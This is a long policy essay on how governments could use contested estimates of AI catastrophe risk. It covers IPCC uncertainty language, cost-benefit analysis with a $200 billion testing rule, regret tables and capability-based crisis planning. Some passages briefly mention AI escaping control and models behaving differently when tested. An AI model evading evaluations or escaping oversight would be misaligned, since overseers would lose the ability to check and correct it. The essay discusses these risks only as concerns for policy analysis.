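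The IPCC lets authors base a likelihood on expert judgment, so the XPT's forecasts could count as evidence for one. But confidence in that likelihood should be high, and the XPT's two groups still differed eightfold after four months of discussion, which doesn't meet that standard. A report could still give both medians as facts about what forecasters believe.

A panel could also divide the extinction finding into steps. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk thought that AI would probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100, so the panel might report high agreement on that but low agreement on whether people would then lose control. A minister would then know where the experts disagree, which a single p(doom) can't show.

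### What the lowest band hides

If the panel ignored its own rule and gave extinction a likelihood, it would call the AI experts' 3% "very unlikely", or "extremely unlikely" using the extra term. It would call both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the public's 1 in 30 million "exceptionally unlikely", although the second is more than 100,000 times smaller.

The $200 billion rule's break-even probability of 0.045% also falls in the "exceptionally unlikely" band. If the rule removes a tenth of the risk, its expected benefit is $4.4 trillion at the top of the band and about $15 million at 1 in 30 million. A government told only that the risk was "exceptionally unlikely" couldn't tell whether the rule's expected benefit exceeded its cost.

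The top of the scale has the same defect, since Yampolskiy's 99.99% and a forecast of 99% are both "virtually certain". Egg Syntax acknowledges that AI researchers sometimes need more extreme terms and suggests that they give numbers in those cases. A panel could also split the lowest band at 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, but this would help only if the panel had good reasons for choosing one new band over another. People's estimates of such small probabilities can change by orders of magnitude with the format of the question.

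### Whether AI should copy the system

The best reason to copy the IPCC is that its scales let researchers report a serious danger without inventing a probability for it. Many AI researchers now have to choose between a number they don't trust and a vague warning. "Limited evidence, low agreement" is more informative than "meaningful risk", and the traceable account lets critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor see what the judgment is based on.

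But climate scientists have advantages that AI researchers lack. Many groups model the same physical system, compare the results with measurements and publish in a very large literature. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI could escape control. A panel that applied the rules would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" beside most of the questions that matter for p(doom), and a government can't compare that phrase with a break-even probability.

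Even an IPCC likelihood may be unsuitable for that comparison. Dethier (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to whichever statistical method the IPCC authors used. If so, the likelihoods are neither frequencies nor degrees of belief, and multiplying them by a loss could be a mistake.

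Climate scientists have also had trouble applying the system. *Confident, likely, or both* describes complaints that authors used the terms inconsistently in the panel's fifth assessment and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. AI researchers would start with less practice using the scales and more disagreement among themselves.

They would also have less time. The IPCC publishes a major report roughly every five years, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable for the next set of reports. If AI's task length kept doubling every four to seven months, it would double about nine to fifteen times in five years. The UN's AI panel plans to report every year, according to its page on the *Preliminary Report*, and that schedule would suit the subject much better.

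A panel that looks for wording everyone can accept may also leave out the most worrying possibilities. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) argue that the IPCC's way of expressing uncertainty makes its reports conservative. Mastrandrea and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and encouraged authors to describe unlikely outcomes with large consequences. The problem is greater for AI extinction because the unlikely outcome is the whole subject. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, and a sentence that gave only the median of 3% would omit their estimates. An AI panel could include them by printing the spread of individual estimates beside the agreed wording, much as the NRC published separate results for its two sets of earthquake estimates.

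## Put the probability into a cost-benefit analysis

A cost-benefit analysis needs a number for the probability of catastrophe, as well as for the loss and the policy's effect, because an analyst can't multiply a phrase like "exceptionally unlikely" by a sum of money.

The $4,400 trillion loss in the running example is about 340 million Americans multiplied by roughly $13 million, a typical US government value for a statistical life. Economists derive this value from what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or the extra wages they will accept to slightly increase it, so it is not the price of a particular person. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

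The value assigned to a life affects the result much less than the eightfold disagreement about the probability does. The table of official values that accompanies the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. Using the 2025 value raises the loss to about $4,800 trillion and lowers the rule's break-even probability from 0.045% to 0.041%. Agencies have also disagreed about how to value children's lives. The consumer safety regulator used to count a child's life at twice the adult value, but dropped the practice in a Federal Register notice (2026). Doubling the value for children would raise the loss by about a fifth.

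The $4,400 trillion leaves out property, everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born.

### How much the rule achieves

The analysts assumed the rule would remove a tenth of the risk. The table shows how the expected benefit shrinks if the rule removes less while the cost stays at $200 billion.

| Share of the risk removed | 1 in 30 million | 0.38% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth | $15 million | $1.7 trillion | $13 trillion |
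| a hundredth | $1.5 million | $170 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| a thousandth | $150,000 | $17 billion | $130 billion |

If the rule removes only a thousandth of the risk, it fails the cost-benefit test even at the AI experts' figure of 3%. It would save about 10,000 American lives on average, at a cost of nearly $20 million each.

The rule's effect therefore matters as much as p(doom), and it is also a guess. Thousands of people have estimated the probability of AI catastrophe in surveys and tournaments, but few have estimated how much a particular rule would change it. An analyst could break the guess into parts. Suppose the rule covers developers who account for 80% of the risk, outside testers find half of the dangerous faults, and developers permanently fix a quarter of those. The rule then removes 10% of the risk. If the testers find only a tenth of the faults and developers permanently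 fix a tenth of those, it removes 0.8%. Trials with planted faults could supply some of these numbers now.

The rule could also increase the risk of catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do. A higher p(doom) would then be a reason to reject the rule, because it would add to a larger risk.

### What US regulators have to do

Since 1981, presidents have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. The instructions are in Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003 and replaced in 2023. OMB restored the 2003 version after the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered it to. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 version of the guidance on federal programmes.

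The 2003 circular requires a formal analysis of uncertainty when a rule's economic effects reach $1 billion a year. Analysts give each uncertain quantity a range of values with probabilities, then report how the net benefit varies. For the $200 billion rule, a very simple version would treat the six combinations in the last two columns of the table as equally likely. A minister should see both that the average benefit is about $2.8 trillion, far above the cost, and that the cost exceeds the benefit in three of the six combinations.

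When scientific uncertainty is too great to assign probabilities, the circular lets analysts present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. It also recommends break-even analysis for important benefits that nobody can quantify, and analysts could also apply it to the probability of an AI catastrophe. But the circular doesn't explain how to decide whether the true probability is above 1 in 2,200.

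Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) argues that this guidance is vague and that decision science has since moved beyond it. It suggests borrowing from the rules then in force for environmental impact statements. Under those rules, agencies had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and not based on pure conjecture. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say that extinction from AI fails this test, while the AI Futures Project would probably say that it passes.

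The return to the 2003 version also affects the calculation in other ways. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the 2023 version encouraged a global perspective and set a default discount rate of 2%. The 2003 version focuses on people in the United States and uses rates of 3% and 7%, which give less weight to losses far in the future.

A rule that passes a cost-benefit analysis may still not be adopted. The 2025 order tells agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and to offset the new regulation's costs with the savings, unless the law requires otherwise. An AI rule that cost $200 billion would need $200 billion of savings elsewhere, even if its expected benefit were $13 trillion. The order exempts national security regulations, so the rule could avoid these requirements if the government classified it as one.

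Agencies now face looser standards for repealing rules than for adopting them. A White House memo of October 2025 cut the review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, according to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025). The memo allows qualitative arguments but tells agencies to quantify where they can, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda*. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, criticize the administration for having agencies repeal rules without regard to benefits and costs. The requirement to analyze benefits and costs remains, and in November 2026 two tax specialists were still arguing for exempting tax and transfer rules from it, as Speck (2026) reported in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

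### Three earlier calculations

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each of the six billion people then alive, and called this estimate conservative. If a particle collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying the Earth each year, the expected loss would be $60 million a year. Posner knew that such probabilities were little more than guesses. He suggested looking for a level of spending that is clearly worth its cost across the plausible range of probabilities, even if nobody can find the best level.

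Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that governments should spend much more on prevention, even if governments care only about people alive today. They use Toby Ord's estimates that the next century carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. They count only disasters that kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

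At $13 million per life, a 1% risk to every American is an expected loss of about $44 trillion, so measures that removed a hundredth of that risk would be worth $440 billion. Anyone who rejects Ord's 10% estimate for AI can leave it out and still have a risk of about 0.45% from pandemics and nuclear war. There would still be a case for spending on catastrophes in general, but the case for spending on AI depends on Ord's estimate. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates their most speculative, and say that a risk often only has to exceed some low value to justify spending.

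In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He notes that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. He uses the 4% only as a benchmark and doesn't claim that it was the right amount.

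In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. They should spend more until the last dollar gives up as much enjoyment today as it protects in the future. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this gives

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when everyone spends 1% more, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V*, since he values a remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so the United States should spend nearly 2% of GDP, or about $500 billion, on AI safety every year.

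Jones considers these values cautious. His full model adds diminishing returns. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the average was still above 8%, even though he gave future generations no value.

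The result depends heavily on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and nobody has data on that. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate somewhere between 0 and 99% of the removable risk. If it would eliminate less than about 15%, optimal spending in his equation is zero, even at a risk of 1%. Optimal spending is also zero if a year's GDP would eliminate 50% of the removable risk but the risk is below about 0.24%.

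The choice of forecasters matters too. Jones's 1% is a risk over roughly the next decade, whereas the XPT's forecasts are for AI-caused extinction by 2050. The superforecasters' 0.03% is too low to justify any spending in his model, but the AI experts' 1.1% would justify a great deal of it.

### One price for every life

Americans couldn't pay $4,400 trillion, about 150 times the country's GDP. Critics can fairly question whether a value of life derived from slightly dangerous jobs makes sense when everyone might die. Most people who would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death don't have $13 million to pay to avoid certain death. Jones accounts for this by giving each dollar more weight as a person has fewer left. Without that adjustment, a rough version of his calculation gives a recommended spending level of 40% of GDP instead of 15.8%.

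The problem is smaller for the $200 billion rule, which would cost each American about $590. Using the superforecasters' figure, the rule would cut each person's risk of death by 0.038 percentage points, or 1 in 2,600. The official value of a statistical life implies that people would pay nearly $5,000 for that reduction. The rule would still pass the cost-benefit test if a statistical life were worth only $1.6 million.

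The same method could also undervalue extinction. It treats the catastrophe as 340 million separate deaths, but many people would think it worse for everyone to die at once, leaving no children and nobody to continue what they had built.

### Later losses and future people

So far the calculation has treated the catastrophe as immediate. Suppose instead that it would come in 40 years, while the government pays for the rule today.

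| Discount rate | Benefit at 0.38% | Benefit at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.7 trillion | $13 trillion |
| 2% | $760 billion | $6 trillion |
| 3% | $510 billion | $4 trillion |
| 7% | $110 billion | $880 billion |

At a 7% discount rate, the rule fails the cost-benefit test if we use the superforecasters' estimate. That rate reflects what private investors could earn with the money, and many economists think it is far too high for decisions that affect later generations. People will probably also be richer in 40 years and so willing to pay more for safety, which would offset part of the discount.

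Counting future people has the opposite effect. If ten quadrillion people could live after us and each life were worth $13 million without discounting, the $200 billion rule would pass if it cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 650 billion. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots", because it would let a government impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Many voters also reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley would have governments justify most spending by its benefits to present people. Governments could then add projects that mainly protect the distant future, such as refuges, as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

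### Pascal's wager

Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. Critics of p(doom) sometimes say that advocates of AI safety make the same argument, multiplying an enormous loss by a probability they can't defend.

The comparison is fair when the loss has no limit. It fits the 1 in 650 billion case much better than the original example, which caps the loss at $4,400 trillion. With that cap, a probability of 1 in 30 million justifies spending only $15 million. Estimates of 0.38% and 3% also aren't tiny by the standards of safety policy, since aviation regulators act on risks of one in a billion per flight-hour.

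A more careful critic might object that if the rule removes a thousandth of a 3% risk, there is a 99.997% chance that it makes no difference. A seat-belt law with the same expected benefit would almost certainly save thousands of people, whereas the AI rule would save everyone or no one. But either law reduces each citizen's risk of death by the same amount, 1 in 33,000, and citizens have no obvious reason to value that reduction less because the AI rule would save everyone together. A government that still prefers the more certain benefit should say that it is departing from expected value.

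### Losses without a limit

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss from climate change could be unbounded. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more when people have less. In one standard formula, each halving of consumption does twice as much harm as the one before. If each halving is also half as likely as the one before, each adds the same amount to the expected loss. Consumption in the formula can halve any number of times, so the expected loss has no upper limit.

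Weitzman argued that limited evidence can produce tails so fat that a cost-benefit analysis would recommend giving up almost everything to avoid the danger. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, people who have seen only a few don't know how wide the curve is, and once they allow for that, they must assign extreme outcomes a much higher probability. To avoid the absurd recommendation, analysts have to cap the loss somewhere, and the answer may then depend more on the cap than on the data.

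William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only if the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if death were infinitely bad, since they cross roads and drive to work. With a finite value of life, the expected loss from extinction can't exceed that value times the number of people. This answers the mathematical objection for AI extinction, but the break-even probability still depends on the value chosen, and doubling that value halves the probability.

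### What delay would cost

The rule's $200 billion cost might leave out its largest effect, a possible delay in the benefits of AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer, because AI would then add years of life as well as put them at risk.

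About three million Americans die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and the rule delays it by a year. At $13 million per life, the delay costs $3.9 trillion. This raises the rule's total cost to $4.1 trillion and its break-even probability from 0.045% to about 0.93%. The rule would then fail the cost-benefit test at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% but pass it at the AI experts' 3%.

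The $3.9 trillion estimate is probably too high, since most people who die are old and medicine might give them only a few more years. A rule requiring developers to test their models also might not delay anything by a full year. But anyone who uses the value of a statistical life to count the deaths a rule prevents also has to use it to count the deaths the rule causes.

### When regulators may plan for the worst

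Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal cost-benefit analysis from 2009 to 2012, generally defends the method. But in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argues that regulators may sometimes set aside expected value and choose the option with the least bad worst case. They may do so when they can't assign probabilities, one option could end in catastrophe, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much or create a comparable danger.

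A testing rule that costs $200 billion, or $590 a person, could meet these conditions. A ban on advanced AI would be less likely to meet them, because it could cost trillions in lost medical progress and might leave the technology to a less careful country. Sunstein has long criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids every risk would also forbid the precautions.

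People dispute whether AI meets the first condition. A worst-case rule ignores the probability, which loses nothing if regulators know nothing about it, but wastes useful information if they have good reason to think it is nearer 0.1% than 10%. Regulators also need some idea of the probability to apply the condition on cost, because how much is too much to spend depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is.

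## Choose a policy without an agreed probability

Advisers who can't agree on a probability may still agree on a policy. Robust decision-making is a method for finding a policy that does acceptably in many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study for the American research organisation RAND.

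Analysts usually forecast the future and then look for the policy that suits the forecast. Lempert, Popper and Bankes start with a policy and look for futures in which it fails. Analysts repeat four steps:

1. The people making the decision list their options, what they are uncertain about, the models that link actions to results, and how they will measure success.
2. A computer runs each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
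3. Analysts work out what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
4. They weigh the trade-offs, redesign the option to deal with its weakness, and test it again.

### A water plan for southern California

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of southern California, wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 possible futures with different climates, water prices and progress on recycling (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*). In nearly 120 of them, the combined cost of the plan and any water shortages was at least 20% higher than the agency's best estimate.

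Costs rose this much only when three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, less of it soaked into the region's underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then tested a version of the plan in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. With the same initial investments, this reduced the number of expensive futures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which reduced the number to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change supported it, since they could see the original plan's weakness without accepting a forecast.

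### The $200 billion rule in nine futures

Analysts often compare options by their regret, which is how far each falls short of the best option in the same future. For the $200 billion rule, suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 1 in 30 million, 0.38% or 3%, and the rule might remove a tenth of that risk, remove a thousandth, or backfire and raise it by a hundredth. These possibilities combine into nine futures. In each, the better choice between adopting and declining the rule has no regret, so the table gives only the regret of the other.

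| Effect of the rule | Risk of 1 in 30 million | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth | adopting: $200 billion | declining: $1.47 trillion | declining: $13 trillion |
| Removes a thousandth | adopting: $200 billion | adopting: $183 billion | adopting: $68 billion |
| Raises it by a hundredth | adopting: $200 billion | adopting: $367 billion | adopting: $1.52 trillion |

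At a 3% risk, the expected loss is $132 trillion. If the rule works, it costs $200 billion and cuts that loss by a tenth, or $13.2 trillion, so a government that declines it gives up a net $13 trillion. If it backfires, it adds $1.32 trillion to the expected loss, on top of the $200 billion cost.

Declining is the better choice in seven of the nine futures. But its largest regret is $13 trillion, compared with $1.52 trillion for adopting. A government that follows the minimax regret rule, which is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, should therefore adopt.

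This choice depends on the value put on the loss, but only a large change in that value would reverse it. Adopting the rule has the smaller maximum regret as long as the loss is worth more than about $148 trillion, or roughly $440,000 for each American. The example uses $13 million a life, which is far above that level. Richard Posner used $100,000 a life, and at that value the rule would never be worth its cost.

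The result is more sensitive to how badly the rule might backfire. If it could raise the risk by a tenth instead of a hundredth, the largest regret from adopting it would be $13.4 trillion, and the government should decline. People may oppose the rule because they think AI rules are dangerous or because they think they are useless, but only the view that they are dangerous can change the minimax choice.

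Lempert, Popper and Bankes prefer to look for options with small regret across a wide range of futures, and let the people involved argue about the exceptions. They don't recommend following minimax regret mechanically. They note that the number of people who hold a view doesn't affect the result, and that participants can manipulate it by misstating how seriously they take a future.

### Where precaution points

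Maximin, the cautious method for deciding with a set of probabilities, gives a different answer here. If the government declines the rule, the worst case is a 3% risk, with an expected loss of $132 trillion. If it adopts the rule, the worst case is that the risk is 3% and the rule backfires, with an expected loss of $133.5 trillion. Maximin therefore favors declining, although the rule might have saved $13 trillion.

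*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in climate economics, describes worst-case rules as often too conservative and discusses minimax regret as an alternative. The AI example also illustrates Cass Sunstein's point that precautions carry risks too: once analysts include the dangers of regulation, a worst-case rule can favour not regulating AI companies. A precautionary law must therefore specify whose actions need justification. A law that requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it places that burden on them.

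### Start small and tighten

The water agency reduced its risk mostly by planning to change course. The government could similarly spend $20 billion in the first year on trials in which testers plant faults in AI systems and count how many the rule would catch and fix. The trials themselves provide no protection. If they show that the rule would remove a tenth of the risk, the government imposes it for the remaining nine years at $20 billion a year and gets nine-tenths of the benefit. Otherwise it stops. The table gives the regret of this staged option.

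| Effect of the rule | Risk of 1 in 30 million | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth | $200 billion | $167 billion | $1.32 trillion |
| Removes a thousandth | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Raises it by a hundredth | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |

The largest regret is now $1.32 trillion, slightly less than for adopting the full rule at once. But if the trials took two years, the largest regret would double to $2.64 trillion, and adopting the full rule at once would be better. The trials also have to be reliable, because if they could wrongly show that a good rule doesn't work, the largest regret would return to $13 trillion.

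The government could instead impose the full rule now and repeal it after a year if the trials went badly. That would lower the largest regret to $200 billion, provided the government really would repeal it. Staged plans can also be an excuse to avoid a decision. Lempert, Popper and Bankes warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be flexible to leave a hard choice to someone else. A government can guard against this by specifying in the original law what evidence it will use, when it must decide and how it will respond to each result.

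### AI policies across the estimates

The same comparison gives a rough ranking of proposed AI policies. Each entry is a judgment about a typical version of the policy, and a badly designed version could do worse.

| Policy | If the risk is negligible | If the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | cheap, and helps prevent ordinary failures | gives warning but stops nothing by itself |
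| Evaluation of models | modest cost, and finds ordinary faults | can show when to tighten the rules, unless models behave differently in tests |
| Resilience measures, such as better cyber defence and disease surveillance | useful against hackers and natural outbreaks | limit the damage from misuse, but may do little against an AI far more capable than people |
| If-then commitments | cost little unless a model reaches the trigger | can be strong if someone detects the trigger and enforces the response |
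| Licensing | burdens developers and may favour large companies | can keep a dangerous model off the market |
| A pause | delays medicine and other benefits for nothing | may reduce the risk most, if other countries pause too |

The first three are easy to defend at almost any probability of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies like these, which suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their general approach in *AI as Normal Technology* is resilience, which means making society better able to absorb shocks it can't predict.

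A reader's comment under the first essay raises a good objection by asking whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high. Suppose a reporting system costs $1 billion, saves more than that by preventing ordinary accidents, and removes a ten-thousandth of the risk of catastrophe. It easily passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which requires policies to do well at negligible risk. At a 3% risk, it also prevents an expected loss of $13 billion. But if the $200 billion rule would have removed a tenth of that risk, a government that adopted only the reporting system would give up nearly $13 trillion in expected benefits. The test therefore limits regret only at the low risks on the left of the table.

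Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to backfire, as in the bottom row of the regret table. If they are right, resilience is the better choice at every level of risk, but their forecast is as uncertain as the ones they reject.

If-then commitments try to satisfy both sides by linking burdensome measures to evidence. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then it will not release the model without specified safeguards. Nobody has to predict when that will happen. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends similar conditional controls for governments' own use of AI, because good governance can't depend on a single forecast of progress to 2030.

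These commitments have proved weaker in practice. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Competition also makes promises hard to keep. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify. Governments could enforce the promises, but only if they can detect a crossed threshold and have the legal power to act.

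### Preparing for crises nobody can rank

Governments also need to be able to respond if prevention fails. Many prepare by ranking threats by likelihood and impact, which can leave them ready for the wrong crisis. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020. Britain had not planned for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as Covid did.

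They propose planning around capabilities instead, as defence and homeland security planners already do. A capability is something a government can do to a particular target, such as shutting down the computers running an escaped AI. The team collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each class it varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible. Raters then judged whether each capability was relevant to each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help and what harm it might do to others.

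A government can apply different priorities to the same ratings. It might look for capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing serious harm, or only for those that are essential in the worst scenarios. In a pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, which favoured containing AI systems already in use. All but one of the capabilities needed advance preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once.

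The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each, so Mengesha and colleagues treat the ranking as tentative. If a larger study confirms it, governments could start with coordination before they agree on how likely any crisis is. Naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, for example, would cost very little.

Other researchers have also begun to plan without a forecast. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests generating thousands of AI scenarios by computer and looking for policies that do well in almost all of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win or slow the race to AGI. Shenk, Chessen and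 colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises in which 119 officials and experts responded to a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Such exercises can expose gaps in a government's response without an estimate of how likely the scenario is, but all ten tested the same scenario.

### Where judgments of likelihood return

Anyone who uses these methods has to decide which futures to include, and that decision can determine the answer. In the nine futures above, minimax regret favours adopting the $200 billion rule. If the government drops the future with a 3% risk and a rule that removes a tenth of that risk, the largest regret from declining falls to $1.47 trillion. The largest regret from adopting is still $1.52 trillion, so the government should now decline. The obvious reason to drop a future is that it seems too unlikely,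 which is a judgement about probability.

Climate economists have the same difficulty. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses earlier studies that minimised regret across six leading climate models, and objects that they had no justification for assuming one of the six was correct. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 model structures, which makes it less likely that an important possibility is missing, although someone still had to choose which structures to include.

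Mengesha and colleagues give each of their own scenarios equal weight, but admit that "library composition becomes the implicit weighting". They cite an American planning exercise in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) make the objection more general. The water agency's final plan met the cost goal in 175 of 200 futures, and the original plan met it in about 80. An analyst who concludes from these counts that the final plan is better has to weight the futures equally, which is much like giving each a probability of 1 in 200.

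Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply for people who use a set of probabilities instead of a set of futures. If no probability in the set is supposed to be the correct one, counting them doesn't mean giving each a chance of being correct. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because supporters of robust decision-making often call the probabilities "unknown", as if a correct one existed. The reply fails for a set of futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

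Another objection to regret is that it depends on the list of options. Suppose someone adds a ten-year pause on advanced AI that would halve the risk and cost $40 trillion in delayed benefits. At a 3% risk, the pause is worth $26 trillion after costs, so the regret of every other option rises.

| Option | Largest regret without the pause on the list | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | $1.52 trillion | $27.5 trillion |
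| Decline | $13 trillion | $26 trillion |
| Pause | – | $40 trillion |

The government rejects the pause because it has the largest maximum regret of the three options. But including the pause leads the government to decline the rule, which it would otherwise have adopted. Campaigners could therefore defeat a rule by proposing a more drastic measure alongside it.

Mogensen and Thorstad would avoid this by judging policies against a fixed standard, such as a maximum acceptable risk. They add that a catastrophe is terrible even if nothing could have prevented it, although regret would then be zero. This is a strong argument for a fixed standard when survival is at stake, but the government then has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

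### The defenders' answer

Supporters of robust decision-making still use likelihoods, but only at the end, when testing has reduced the problem to a few comparisons. Lempert, Popper and Bankes tested a plan for sustainable development that set pollution targets but relaxed them if they cost more than 1% of GDP. It did badly in 51 of 2,278 futures. They calculated that each of those 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures before another plan was better. The 51 would then have a combined probability of about 18%. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is below 18%.

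They also argue that leaving out a future that matters is a worse mistake than including an impossible one, because people can examine a troubling future later and discard it if it makes no sense. This works well for a water agency, whose worst futures are still droughts, but it is less reassuring for AI, where people can imagine almost any disaster and one extreme future can determine the result.

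Analysts can also vary the probabilities themselves. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND ran a model with 17 uncertain quantities when Congress was considering whether to renew federal terrorism insurance in 2007. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would compensate uninsured owners afterwards. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. RAND found that the programme saved money under almost any other assumption about compensation, across a wide range of attack probabilities, and Congress renewed it.

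The same approach makes the choice about the $200 billion rule easier to discuss. Suppose the advisers agree that the rule will either cut the risk by a tenth of its current level or raise it by a hundredth. At a 3% risk, the government should adopt the rule unless backfiring is more than about eight and a half times as likely as success. At 0.38%, that limit falls to about four times. At 1 in 30 million, the rule isn't worth its cost even if it works. If everyone agrees that the rule would work and disagrees only about whether the risk is 1 in 30 million or 0.38%, the government should adopt it unless it thinks the lower figure is more than about seven times as likely to be right as the higher one.

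## See how governments and international bodies treat the numbers

Officials publish probabilities for floods, pandemics and power cuts, but rarely for AI catastrophe. Most describe that risk in words or ask companies to estimate it.

### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an official scientific consensus on AI risk. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Its executive summary gives no probability for this, but states that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such a risk and are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The full text notes that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely, according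 to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

The contributors would have found it hard to agree on a single figure. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who says 10% to 20%, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks no such estimate is fit for policy.

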